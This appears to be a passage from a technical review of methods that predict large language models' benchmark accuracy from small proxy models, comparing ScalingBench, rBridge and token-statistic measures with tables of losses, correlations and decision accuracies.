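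Leaked text can greatly lower a loss. *Skywork* (2023), the report on a Chinese and English model, compared losses on GSM8K's test questions and answers with losses on similar problems newly written by GPT-4. For 13 of the 14 models it tested, the two losses differed by at most 0.11. The other, Aquila2-34B, had a loss of 0.78 on the real test and 1.29 on the new problems. These losses include the question as well as the answer, so leakage could affect a conditional loss differently.

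Traces offer some protection against leaked test data, because GPT-4o's wording differs from the leaked text. But a model that has memorised the answer 37 will still have a lower loss on the last step and the label. Public traces can also leak into training data, and Koh and colleagues have released theirs.

A good fit to the sigmoid does not rule out contamination, because leaked questions raise the score as they lower the loss, so a contaminated model can stay on the curve. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that many developers mix question-and-answer data into pretraining, and leave the resulting errors to future work. A safer test for choosing between corpora would use newly written problems with new traces. Even then, an unusually low loss on the old problems would only be a reason to investigate, since *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* notes that low loss can have causes other than memorisation.

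### A comparison with ordinary language-model loss

*MiniCPM4* includes one experiment that measured the same small models in both ways. The experiment compared two methods of setting the learning rate. StepLaw is a published formula that predicts the learning rate and batch size from model size and dataset size. μP (maximal update parametrization) changes a model's internal calculations so that a learning rate found on a small model also suits a larger one.

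The team trained eight pairs of models. In each pair, one model had a standard design with StepLaw's learning rate, and the other used μP. The lower loss is in bold.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Language-model loss, StepLaw | Language-model loss, μP | ScalingBench, StepLaw | ScalingBench, μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150M | 4B | 2.1834 | **2.1797** | **0.4310** | 0.4434 |
| 150M | 10B | **2.0335** | 2.0491 | **0.3897** | 0.3915 |
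| 150M | 20B | **1.9608** | 1.9666 | 0.3685 | **0.3677** |
| 360M | 20B | **1.8510** | 1.8547 | 0.3383 | **0.3371** |
| 360M | 40B | 1.7755 | **1.7721** | **0.3172** | 0.3196 |
| 360M | 100B | 1.7274 | **1.7174** | **0.3004** | 0.3045 |
| 700M | 40B | **1.6956** | 1.7091 | **0.2984** | 0.3013 |
| 700M | 100B | **1.6391** | 1.6419 | 0.2805 | **0.2789** |

Language-model loss and ScalingBench rank the models in the same order in only two of the eight pairs, the one with 150 million parameters and 10 billion tokens and the one with 700 million parameters and 40 billion tokens. In the other six, a developer who chose by language-model loss would have picked a different model than one who used ScalingBench.

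The gaps are tiny, however, averaging 0.007 for language-model loss and 0.003 for ScalingBench. The team trained only one model per cell, so the table doesn't show how much the results vary by chance. In *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*, a smaller model's loss varied between seeds by about 0.05 nats, several times the largest gap here. If the order within every pair were random on both measures, the measures would disagree in at least six of eight pairs about 14% of the time.

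The two measures agree when the models differ more. The ranking of the eight StepLaw models is the same under both measures, as is the ranking of the eight μP models. Both losses fall as model size and training increase. They disagree only when a StepLaw model and a μP model have the same size and amount of training data, and so differ little. Averaged over all eight pairs, both losses are about 0.003 lower for StepLaw.

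The experiment therefore shows that the choice of measure can change the decision, at least for single runs with close results. It doesn't show which measure leads to better decisions, because the table contains no task scores. To find out, the team would have had to train larger models with each method, preferably with several seeds, and test them on the tasks. With gaps this small, the larger models might have scored the same.

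The first measure may also not be general-corpus loss in the strict sense. The team calls it training loss and may have measured it on the training text rather than on held-out text. They also changed the data mixture for the last phase of training, so a loss from that phase would apply only to that mixture.

The MiniCPM team calls the differences between μP and StepLaw minimal and says that neither method is consistently better. It notes that both training and evaluation involve randomness, and that its hardware prevented it from using StepLaw's exact batch sizes. A much clearer reason to prefer μP is that it needed far less compute. The team reports that the search for μP's settings took 32 GPU-hours, compared with about a million for the experiments behind StepLaw.

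## Comparative tests of trace-based measures

The MiniCPM team adopted ScalingBench without showing that it predicts task scores better than other losses. Koh and colleagues at Trillion Labs and KAIST compared several losses with their own similar measure, rBridge. Like ScalingBench, rBridge is a loss on a reasoning trace written by GPT-4o, but it omits the label and gives more weight to the tokens in which GPT-4o was more confident.

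### How rBridge weights tokens

GPT-4o gives a probability to each token that it writes. Koh and colleagues hypothesize that the tokens essential to a solution, such as a calculation, get high probabilities, while line breaks, numbering and turns of phrase get lower ones. They therefore use these probabilities as weights. If p_i is the probability that the small model gives to token i, and w_i is GPT-4o's confidence in it, then

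rBridge loss = (1/T) × Σ [−ln p_i × (w_i − w_min) / (w_max − w_min)]

The lowest and highest confidence in the trace are w_min and w_max, so the rescaled weights run from 0 to 1. The two models may split the text into different tokens, so the evaluator gives each letter the probability of the GPT-4o token it belongs to, then averages these probabilities over the letters in each of the small model's tokens.

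This example uses three tokens from a solution to the earlier problem about Tom's pens and assumes that GPT-4o writes "Now" with probability 0.40 and "42" with 0.99. The small model treats "pens" as one token, but GPT-4o writes "pen" with probability 0.90 and then "s" with 0.98, so GPT-4o's confidence in "pens" is (3 × 0.90 + 0.98)/4 = 0.92. The table applies the formula to two invented small models.

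| Token | GPT-4o's confidence | Rescaled weight | Loss, A | Weighted loss, A | Loss, B | Weighted loss, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.40 | 0 | 3.00 | 0 | 1.61 | 0 |
| 42 | 0.99 | 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| pens | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Average | | | 1.57 | 0.55 | 1.17 | 0.61 |

Model A gives "42" a probability of 0.30 and Model B gives it 0.25, but B is much better at predicting "Now". B therefore has the lower unweighted loss, while A, which is better at the multiplication, scores better on rBridge.

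rBridge's weighting works only if GPT-4o's confidence in a token is a good guide to the token's importance. GPT-4o is confident about closing brackets and numbers it has just copied, which matter little. It is least confident where several continuations would be reasonable, which is often the case at the point where a solution settles on a method. If a single token decides the method, rBridge could give that token a weight near zero.

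The weights may also make little difference to most tokens, because GPT-4o's confidence is probably high through most of a trace. Koh and colleagues had it always write its most likely next token.

### Separating the effect of the trace from that of the weights

For their main test, Koh and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter model and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on the same corpus, OLMo-Mix-1124. They took a checkpoint of each model every 250 billion tokens, up to 3,750 billion, for 15 pairs in total. For each measure, they fitted a curve that predicts the large model's accuracy from the small model's value after the same amount of training. The table shows R², the share of the variation in accuracy that the curve explains. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question.

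| Benchmark | Gold-answer loss | Unweighted trace loss | rBridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.853 | 0.947 | 0.944 |
| MATH500 | 0.861 | 0.864 | 0.890 |
| HumanEval | 0.685 | 0.655 | 0.652 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.166 | 0.950 | 0.969 |
| MMLU-Pro (science and engineering) | 0.207 | 0.897 | 0.897 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.139 | 0.890 | 0.890 |
| Average | 0.485 | 0.867 | 0.874 |

Nearly all the improvement over gold-answer loss comes from using a trace. Weighting the tokens adds only 0.007 to the average R² and lowers the average error on held-out checkpoints from 1.46 to 1.38 percentage points. The gain from weighting was a little larger when Koh and colleagues fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter model before testing it (0.820 to 0.846), and about the same when the target had 32 billion parameters (0.820 to 0.826).

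The benefit of the trace also depends on the benchmark. GSM8K and MATH500 come with worked solutions and HumanEval with reference code, so their gold answers probably already contain the steps. On these three, replacing the gold answer with a GPT-4o trace raises the average R² only from 0.80 to 0.82. On the three multiple-choice tests, where the gold answer is only the correct option, the average rises from 0.17 to 0.91.

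The prompt may explain part of that large gap. Koh and colleagues put five examples with written reasoning before every question. If the evaluator then scored the gold answer directly after the question, the examples would have led the model to predict reasoning there instead. Heineman and colleagues found that gold-answer loss on ARC-Challenge was steady enough to order 95% of corpus pairs correctly, so the 0.166 may not apply to gold-answer loss in its usual format.

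The experiment shows that the small model's accuracy is a poor predictor. The average R² was 0.304 for accuracy and 0.375 for token edit distance, one of the measures that Schaeffer and colleagues had proposed. The accuracy of proxies with 7 or 13 billion parameters predicted no better than rBridge did with a 1-billion-parameter proxy.

R² is a safer basis for comparing the measures than average error, which is harder to interpret because the fitted curves have no upper or lower limit. In one comparison, accuracy forecasts based on the probability of the correct answer on CommonsenseQA were off by an average of 1,697 percentage points.

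### The criticism of ScalingBench's labels

Koh and colleagues argue that a proxy model gives a clearer signal on text that resembles its pretraining data. They therefore object to the line breaks and stock phrases in ScalingBench's outputs, because a model's loss on such unfamiliar text may fluctuate for reasons unrelated to the task.

This could be tested only on MATH500, the one benchmark for which ScalingBench's exact text was available. There, a trace without the label had the closest relation to the large model's accuracy. This supports removing the stock phrases, but the comparison changed the phrases and the label together, so it does not show whether a plain label such as "37" does any harm.

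Koh and colleagues could not reproduce ScalingBench on all six benchmarks, so they used the "unweighted trace loss" in the main test as a substitute. The small gap between this substitute and rBridge therefore does not measure how much better rBridge is than ScalingBench as the MiniCPM team used it.

Koh and colleagues also report that, for the 1-billion-parameter model, loss per token was 74.7% lower on GPT-4o's traces than on the benchmarks' own answers. They take this as evidence that the traces are closer to pretraining text. But a trace repeats words and numbers from the question, which makes many of its tokens easy to predict, while an isolated answer option gives the model little information to predict from. The lower loss on traces does not by itself make trace loss a more informative measure.

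### A shared upward trend

The points in the 13-billion-parameter test differ only in how long the models trained. Over 15 checkpoints of one training run, the large model's accuracy mostly rises and the small model's losses on many kinds of text fall. Any two quantities that change steadily with training will be closely correlated, even if neither depends on the other.

For example, suppose the large model's maths accuracy rises by 3 points with every doubling of the training data, and the small model's loss on cookery recipes falls by 0.02 nats per doubling. A linear fit of maths accuracy on recipe loss would then have an R² of 1. The number of training tokens would predict accuracy equally well, without training a small model. Koh and colleagues did not include either the token count or general-corpus loss among their baselines, so the test can't show that a trace predicts accuracy better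 than either of those measures.

A high R² here mainly means that the measure changes smoothly in a small model. That is useful, since accuracy and gold-answer loss often did not. It can also help a developer decide whether to train on 3,500 billion tokens instead of 3,000 billion, one of the uses that Koh and colleagues suggest. But a developer choosing between two corpora needs to know whether a difference between small models at the same point in training predicts a difference between large ones, and this test does not include such comparisons.

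### Ranking corpora with proxies under 100 million parameters

Using the DataDecide models, Koh and colleagues ranked the 25 corpora by the rBridge loss of proxies with 3.7 to 97.9 million parameters, then compared this ranking with the accuracies of the largest models. The two agreed on which corpus was better in about 242 of the 300 pairs, a decision accuracy of 80.8%.

rBridge's advantage was greatest with the smallest proxies. Training a 3.7-million-parameter model on 87 million tokens takes about 2 × 10^15 operations, a few millionths of the target's compute. At that size, ranking the corpora by accuracy was no better than guessing, while rBridge's decision accuracy was up to 27% higher than the baselines'. The best of the five other measures needed at least 100 times as much compute to match rBridge.

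This is better evidence than the checkpoint test because the corpora really differ, but it covers only ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA. Koh and colleagues excluded MATH500 and MMLU-Pro because the target models' own scores on them were too noisy. The result therefore shows that a loss on reasoning traces can rank corpora by their effect on short multiple-choice questions, but not whether it can do so for problems that require written reasoning.

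Koh and colleagues propose a two-stage search that depends partly on this gap. A developer would first discard weak corpora using tiny proxy models and an easy benchmark such as ARC-Challenge, then compare the rest on harder tasks using 1-billion-parameter proxies. Suppose four of 20 candidates survive the first stage, and every model trains on the same number of tokens. If training a 1-billion-parameter model takes one unit of compute, a search with 100-million-parameter proxies in the first stage and a 32-billion-parameter target takes 20 × 0.1 + 4 × 1 + 32 = 38 units. Testing all 20 candidates at 1 billion parameters and training one target would take 52 units, so the first stage saves about a quarter of the compute.

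The saving is worthwhile only if the first stage keeps the best corpora for the hard tasks, which it may not do. Koh and colleagues report in their appendix that using one benchmark to predict the ranking on another gave noisier and, on average, worse results than using the same benchmark for both.

### The transfer between two corpora

In their last experiment, Koh and colleagues used OLMo-Mix-1124 to fit a curve that predicts a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from a 1-billion-parameter model's loss. They then applied the curve to a new corpus of English, multilingual, maths and code text. The table compares the predicted and actual accuracies, in percent, for the new corpus after a trillion tokens of training.

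| Benchmark | Actual, OLMo-Mix | Actual, new corpus | Predicted from trace loss | Predicted from rBridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 10.5 | 8.3 | 9.9 | 8.2 |
| MATH500 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.9 | 51.5 | 52.6 | 52.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10.2 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 8.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 60.4 | 44.6 | 57.5 | 54.3 |

rBridge put the two corpora in the right order on all five benchmarks, and unweighted trace loss did so on four. Two of the five orders mean very little. The MATH500 scores correspond to 14 and 18 correct answers out of 500, a difference of 0.8 points with a standard error of about 1.1. On MMLU-Pro, both large models score close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten options, so there may be no real order to predict. This is also the only benchmark on which rBridge beat unweighted trace loss in the ranking.

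OLMo-Mix was better on the other three benchmarks, so rBridge's correct predictions there amount to one choice repeated three times. Guessing OLMo-Mix every time would have been right on four of the five benchmarks.

The CommonsenseQA result is more informative about how well the curve transfers. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 16 points lower there with the new corpus, but rBridge predicted a drop of only 6. This was the largest error, and it occurred on the benchmark where changing the corpus affected accuracy most. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that changing the corpus shifts the curve relating one loss to another, and the same may happen to a curve relating trace loss to accuracy.

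### Eighty statistics on expert traces

Loss uses only the probability of the correct next token. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, tried to get more information from the same traces. They gave a model a worked solution and calculated ten statistics from its predictions at every position.

Suppose that the next token in the solution is "42", and the model gives 0.40 to "52", its first choice, and 0.30 to "42", its second. The statistics at this position include:

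- loss, which is −ln 0.30 = 1.20;
- top-k accuracy for k = 1, 2, 3 and 5, which is 1 if the correct token is among the model's k most likely tokens and 0 if it is not (here 0 for k = 1, and 1 for the rest);
- the rank of the correct token, which is 2, and the reciprocal rank, which is 0.5;
- the margin between the most likely token and the correct one, which is 0.10;
- wrong-confidence, which is the 0.40 on the first choice because that choice is wrong.

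The tenth statistic is entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary. For each of the ten, Patel and colleagues averaged over the last 1,000 tokens of the trace in eight ways. They weighted all tokens equally, or gave more weight to tokens that are common, rare, likely, unlikely, or at positions where the model is uncertain or certain. The eighth scheme favours tokens whose loss is close to the trace's average. This gives 10 × 8 = 80 measures. If m_t is the statistic at position t and w_t the weight, then each measure is

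Σ w_t × m_t / Σ w_t

The weights come from the tested model or from token counts, so the trace can come from a person or from a commercial model whose probabilities are private. rBridge, by contrast, needs those probabilities. On Patel and colleagues' hardware, the calculation took under five minutes per evaluation, while generating one set of answers to 100 hard problems took about two hours.

### Models from different families

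The researchers first used these measures to rank 18 finished reasoning models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Ministral. The six benchmarks cover competition maths (AIME and HMMT), competition programming (USACO) and difficult questions in science and other subjects (GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA). Three strong open models generated the traces. The table shows the average rank correlation between each measure and accuracy, with signs set so that higher is better.

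| Measure | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| General-corpus loss (on FineWeb) | 0.36 |
| rBridge | 0.33 |
| Best single statistic, chosen on other tasks | 0.54 |
| Combination of three statistics | 0.78 |
| Linear combination of all 80 | 0.81 |

rBridge did no better than loss on web text. Unweighted trace loss was no remedy: on MMLU-Pro its correlation was 0.27, compared with 0.33 for rBridge and 0.52 for general-corpus loss. With only 18 models, a measure unrelated to accuracy would have a correlation that varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.24 on any one benchmark. The differences among the three losses are therefore too small to rank them, but all three are clearly poor guides to models that differ so much in size.

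This is consistent with the success of trace loss on DataDecide. At any one size, the DataDecide models share an architecture, a tokenizer and a training procedure, and none had later training, so differences in their losses come almost entirely from the corpus. Unrelated models differ in many other ways that change the loss without changing ability.

Later training probably matters most, because it can greatly raise the probability a model gives its top-ranked tokens without changing the ranking. Suppose a model gives three candidates for the next token probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and further training sharpens these to 0.89, 0.11 and 0.004. If the trace continues with the second token, the loss on that token rises from 1.20 to 2.20, even though a model that always outputs its top-ranked token would behave as before. Top-2 accuracy is 1 in both cases. This may be why the best single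 statistic across families was a top-1 accuracy that gave extra weight to rare tokens.

Style also matters more when comparing models from different families. A model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 has learned R1's style of reasoning, and may assign a low probability to a correct solution in another model's style. Of the 18 models, 12 are versions of Qwen2.5 or Qwen3, and Qwen3-Next-80B generated some of the traces, so the similarity between these 12 models and Qwen3-Next-80B could have lowered their loss. Finally, all these measures average over tokens, and different tokenizers split the same trace into different tokens.

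### Choosing among 80 measures

The figure of 0.81 is not directly comparable with those for the two loss baselines, because Patel and colleagues used benchmark scores to build the combination. They fitted weights for the 80 measures so that, in each pair of models, the one with the higher accuracy would get the higher total. They fitted the weights on four benchmarks and tested them on the other two, for each of the 15 possible splits. Each time, they fitted the weights to a random 60% of the models, then ranked all 18.

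Testing on new benchmarks is necessary because the best of many measures can look good by luck. If 80 independent measures had nothing to do with accuracy, the best of them would still have an expected correlation of nearly 0.6 with the scores of 18 models on one benchmark. The 80 measures actually tested overlap a great deal, so luck would produce a lower correlation in practice, but choosing in hindsight, with all the scores available, clearly helped. When Patel and colleagues chose the best single statistic this way, its average correlation was 0.62, compared with 0.54 when they chose it without the two test benchmarks. For combinations of three statistics, hindsight raised the average from 0.78 to 0.88.

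Holding out benchmarks removes only part of this advantage, because a model that does well on GPQA usually does well on MMLU-Pro too. The fitting procedure used the scores of about 11 of the 18 models on four benchmarks, so it could partly learn which models are strong and predict the same order on the other two. Testing only on model families absent from the fit would be stricter. With other splits, the correlation was still 0.74 when three benchmarks were held out and half the models were available for fitting. Correlations fell to between 0.36 and 0.70 when five benchmarks were held out, leaving only one for fitting.

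The comparison also needs a simpler baseline. A developer who has scores on four benchmarks for most of the models could rank those models by their average score, without traces. Patel and colleagues did not report how well that works. Their result is strong evidence that token statistics contain information about ability that the loss does not, but it doesn't show how much a developer would gain by adding those statistics to existing scores.

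### The DataDecide test repeated

Patel and colleagues also applied their measures to DataDecide, using proxies with 4 to 90 million parameters and traces written by Llama-3.3-70B. The target ranking was based on average accuracy over all ten multiple-choice tests, a broader test than Koh and colleagues'. The best statistic, top-5 accuracy with more weight on common tokens, exceeded 0.85 decision accuracy with about 1/100,000 of the target's compute. Ranking the corpora by the proxies' benchmark accuracy required more than a tenth of the target's compute to do as well.

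They reran rBridge on the same models, and their best statistic beat it at almost every compute budget. The replication is only approximate because they replaced GPT-4o with Llama-3.3-70B, whose probabilities they could obtain more reliably. LLM360's public release of the code and data, *rBridge*, should make closer replications easier.

Patel and colleagues chose this statistic after seeing how all 80 measures ranked the same 25 corpora. Luck alone can't explain the result, because a random ranking of 25 corpora has a decision accuracy of 50% with a standard deviation of about 7 points, so the best of 80 random rankings would average around 67%. But if several measures were about equally good, picking the best scorer would still inflate its score a little, which could account for some of its lead over rBridge. A test on new corpora would show whether it does.

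The best statistic also depends on the kind of comparison, so a developer can't rely on one just because it worked best in another setting. Frequency-weighted top-5 accuracy was the best statistic for ranking the DataDecide corpora, but it has a negative weight in the best combination of three statistics for comparing unrelated models, which was chosen in hindsight. A model with 4 million parameters is still learning to predict common words, so its success with them indicates how much it has learned. Large reasoning models all predict common words well and differ in other ways.

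### Forecasting Olmo 3's accuracy

For the last test, Patel and colleagues used checkpoints from a single training run of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They fitted curves to the first 80,000 steps and used them to predict accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far. For each benchmark, they chose one of the 80 measures by fitting each to the first half of the early checkpoints and checking its forecasts on the second half, so the choice did not depend on the final score. The table gives the errors in percentage points.

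| Benchmark | Chosen trace statistic | General-corpus loss | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.4 | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| WinoGrande | 1.0 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| Social IQa | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 2.2 | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| PIQA | 2.9 | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| BoolQ | 3.7 | 11.1 | 3.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
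| Mean | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The trace statistics beat general-corpus loss on seven of the ten benchmarks and had less than half its average error. Each error comes from one final checkpoint, so the near-perfect forecasts, including the one from compute with an error of 0.0 on OpenBookQA, are partly luck. The trace measure for each benchmark was also chosen from 80 options, while the loss method had only one validation text.

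The test is easier than a real forecast. Patel and colleagues appear to have measured the trace statistics and the corpus loss at the final checkpoint, then converted those values into accuracy. A developer at step 80,000 would first have to predict the values. The compute column does contain real forecasts, because compute is known in advance.

The researchers tested the missing step separately by fitting a curve to the trace statistics of earlier checkpoints and extrapolating it over about four times as much pretraining. On six reasoning benchmarks, the error averaged 3% of each statistic's range during training. However, they had selected statistics that were easy to extrapolate, and a smooth statistic need not be closely related to accuracy. During Olmo 3's later training, the statistics had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with accuracy, but those checkpoints share the kind of upward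 trend that makes Koh and colleagues' test hard to interpret.

### The cost of choosing the wrong corpus

Both teams judged their rankings of corpora by decision accuracy, which counts every wrongly ordered pair equally. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, examined what such a score guarantees about the corpus a developer picks. Among the DataDecide targets, average accuracy is 7.6 points higher for the best corpus than for the worst. If a measure ranked the worst corpus first and ordered the other 24 perfectly, only 24 of the 300 pairs would be wrong, giving a decision accuracy of 92%. A developer who followed that ranking would still pick the worst corpus and end up 7.6 points below the best.

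Neither rBridge's 80.8% nor the best trace statistic's figure of just over 85% rules out such a mistake. Viola also calculated how much developers actually lose when they choose a corpus by the benchmark accuracy of smaller models. The chosen corpus was within one point of the best for only 4 of 13 proxy sizes. The audit included no trace-based measures.

If a measure's errors are small and random, it will mostly misorder corpora of similar quality, so the worst case is unlikely. Trace-based measures could make a larger and more systematic error, such as ranking a corpus far too high because it teaches GPT-4o's style. The DataDecide corpora are mostly variants of general web collections, so they probably offer little chance to observe this error.

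Reporting how many points the chosen corpus falls short of the best one would reveal such errors. Wang and colleagues, who trained proxies with very small learning rates, reported a gap of this kind. They took the k corpora that a proxy ranked highest and measured how far the best of them fell short of the best corpus overall, using the benchmark scores of larger models tuned separately for each corpus. Koh and colleagues' two-stage search would need the same test, since its first stage only has to keep a good corpus for the second.
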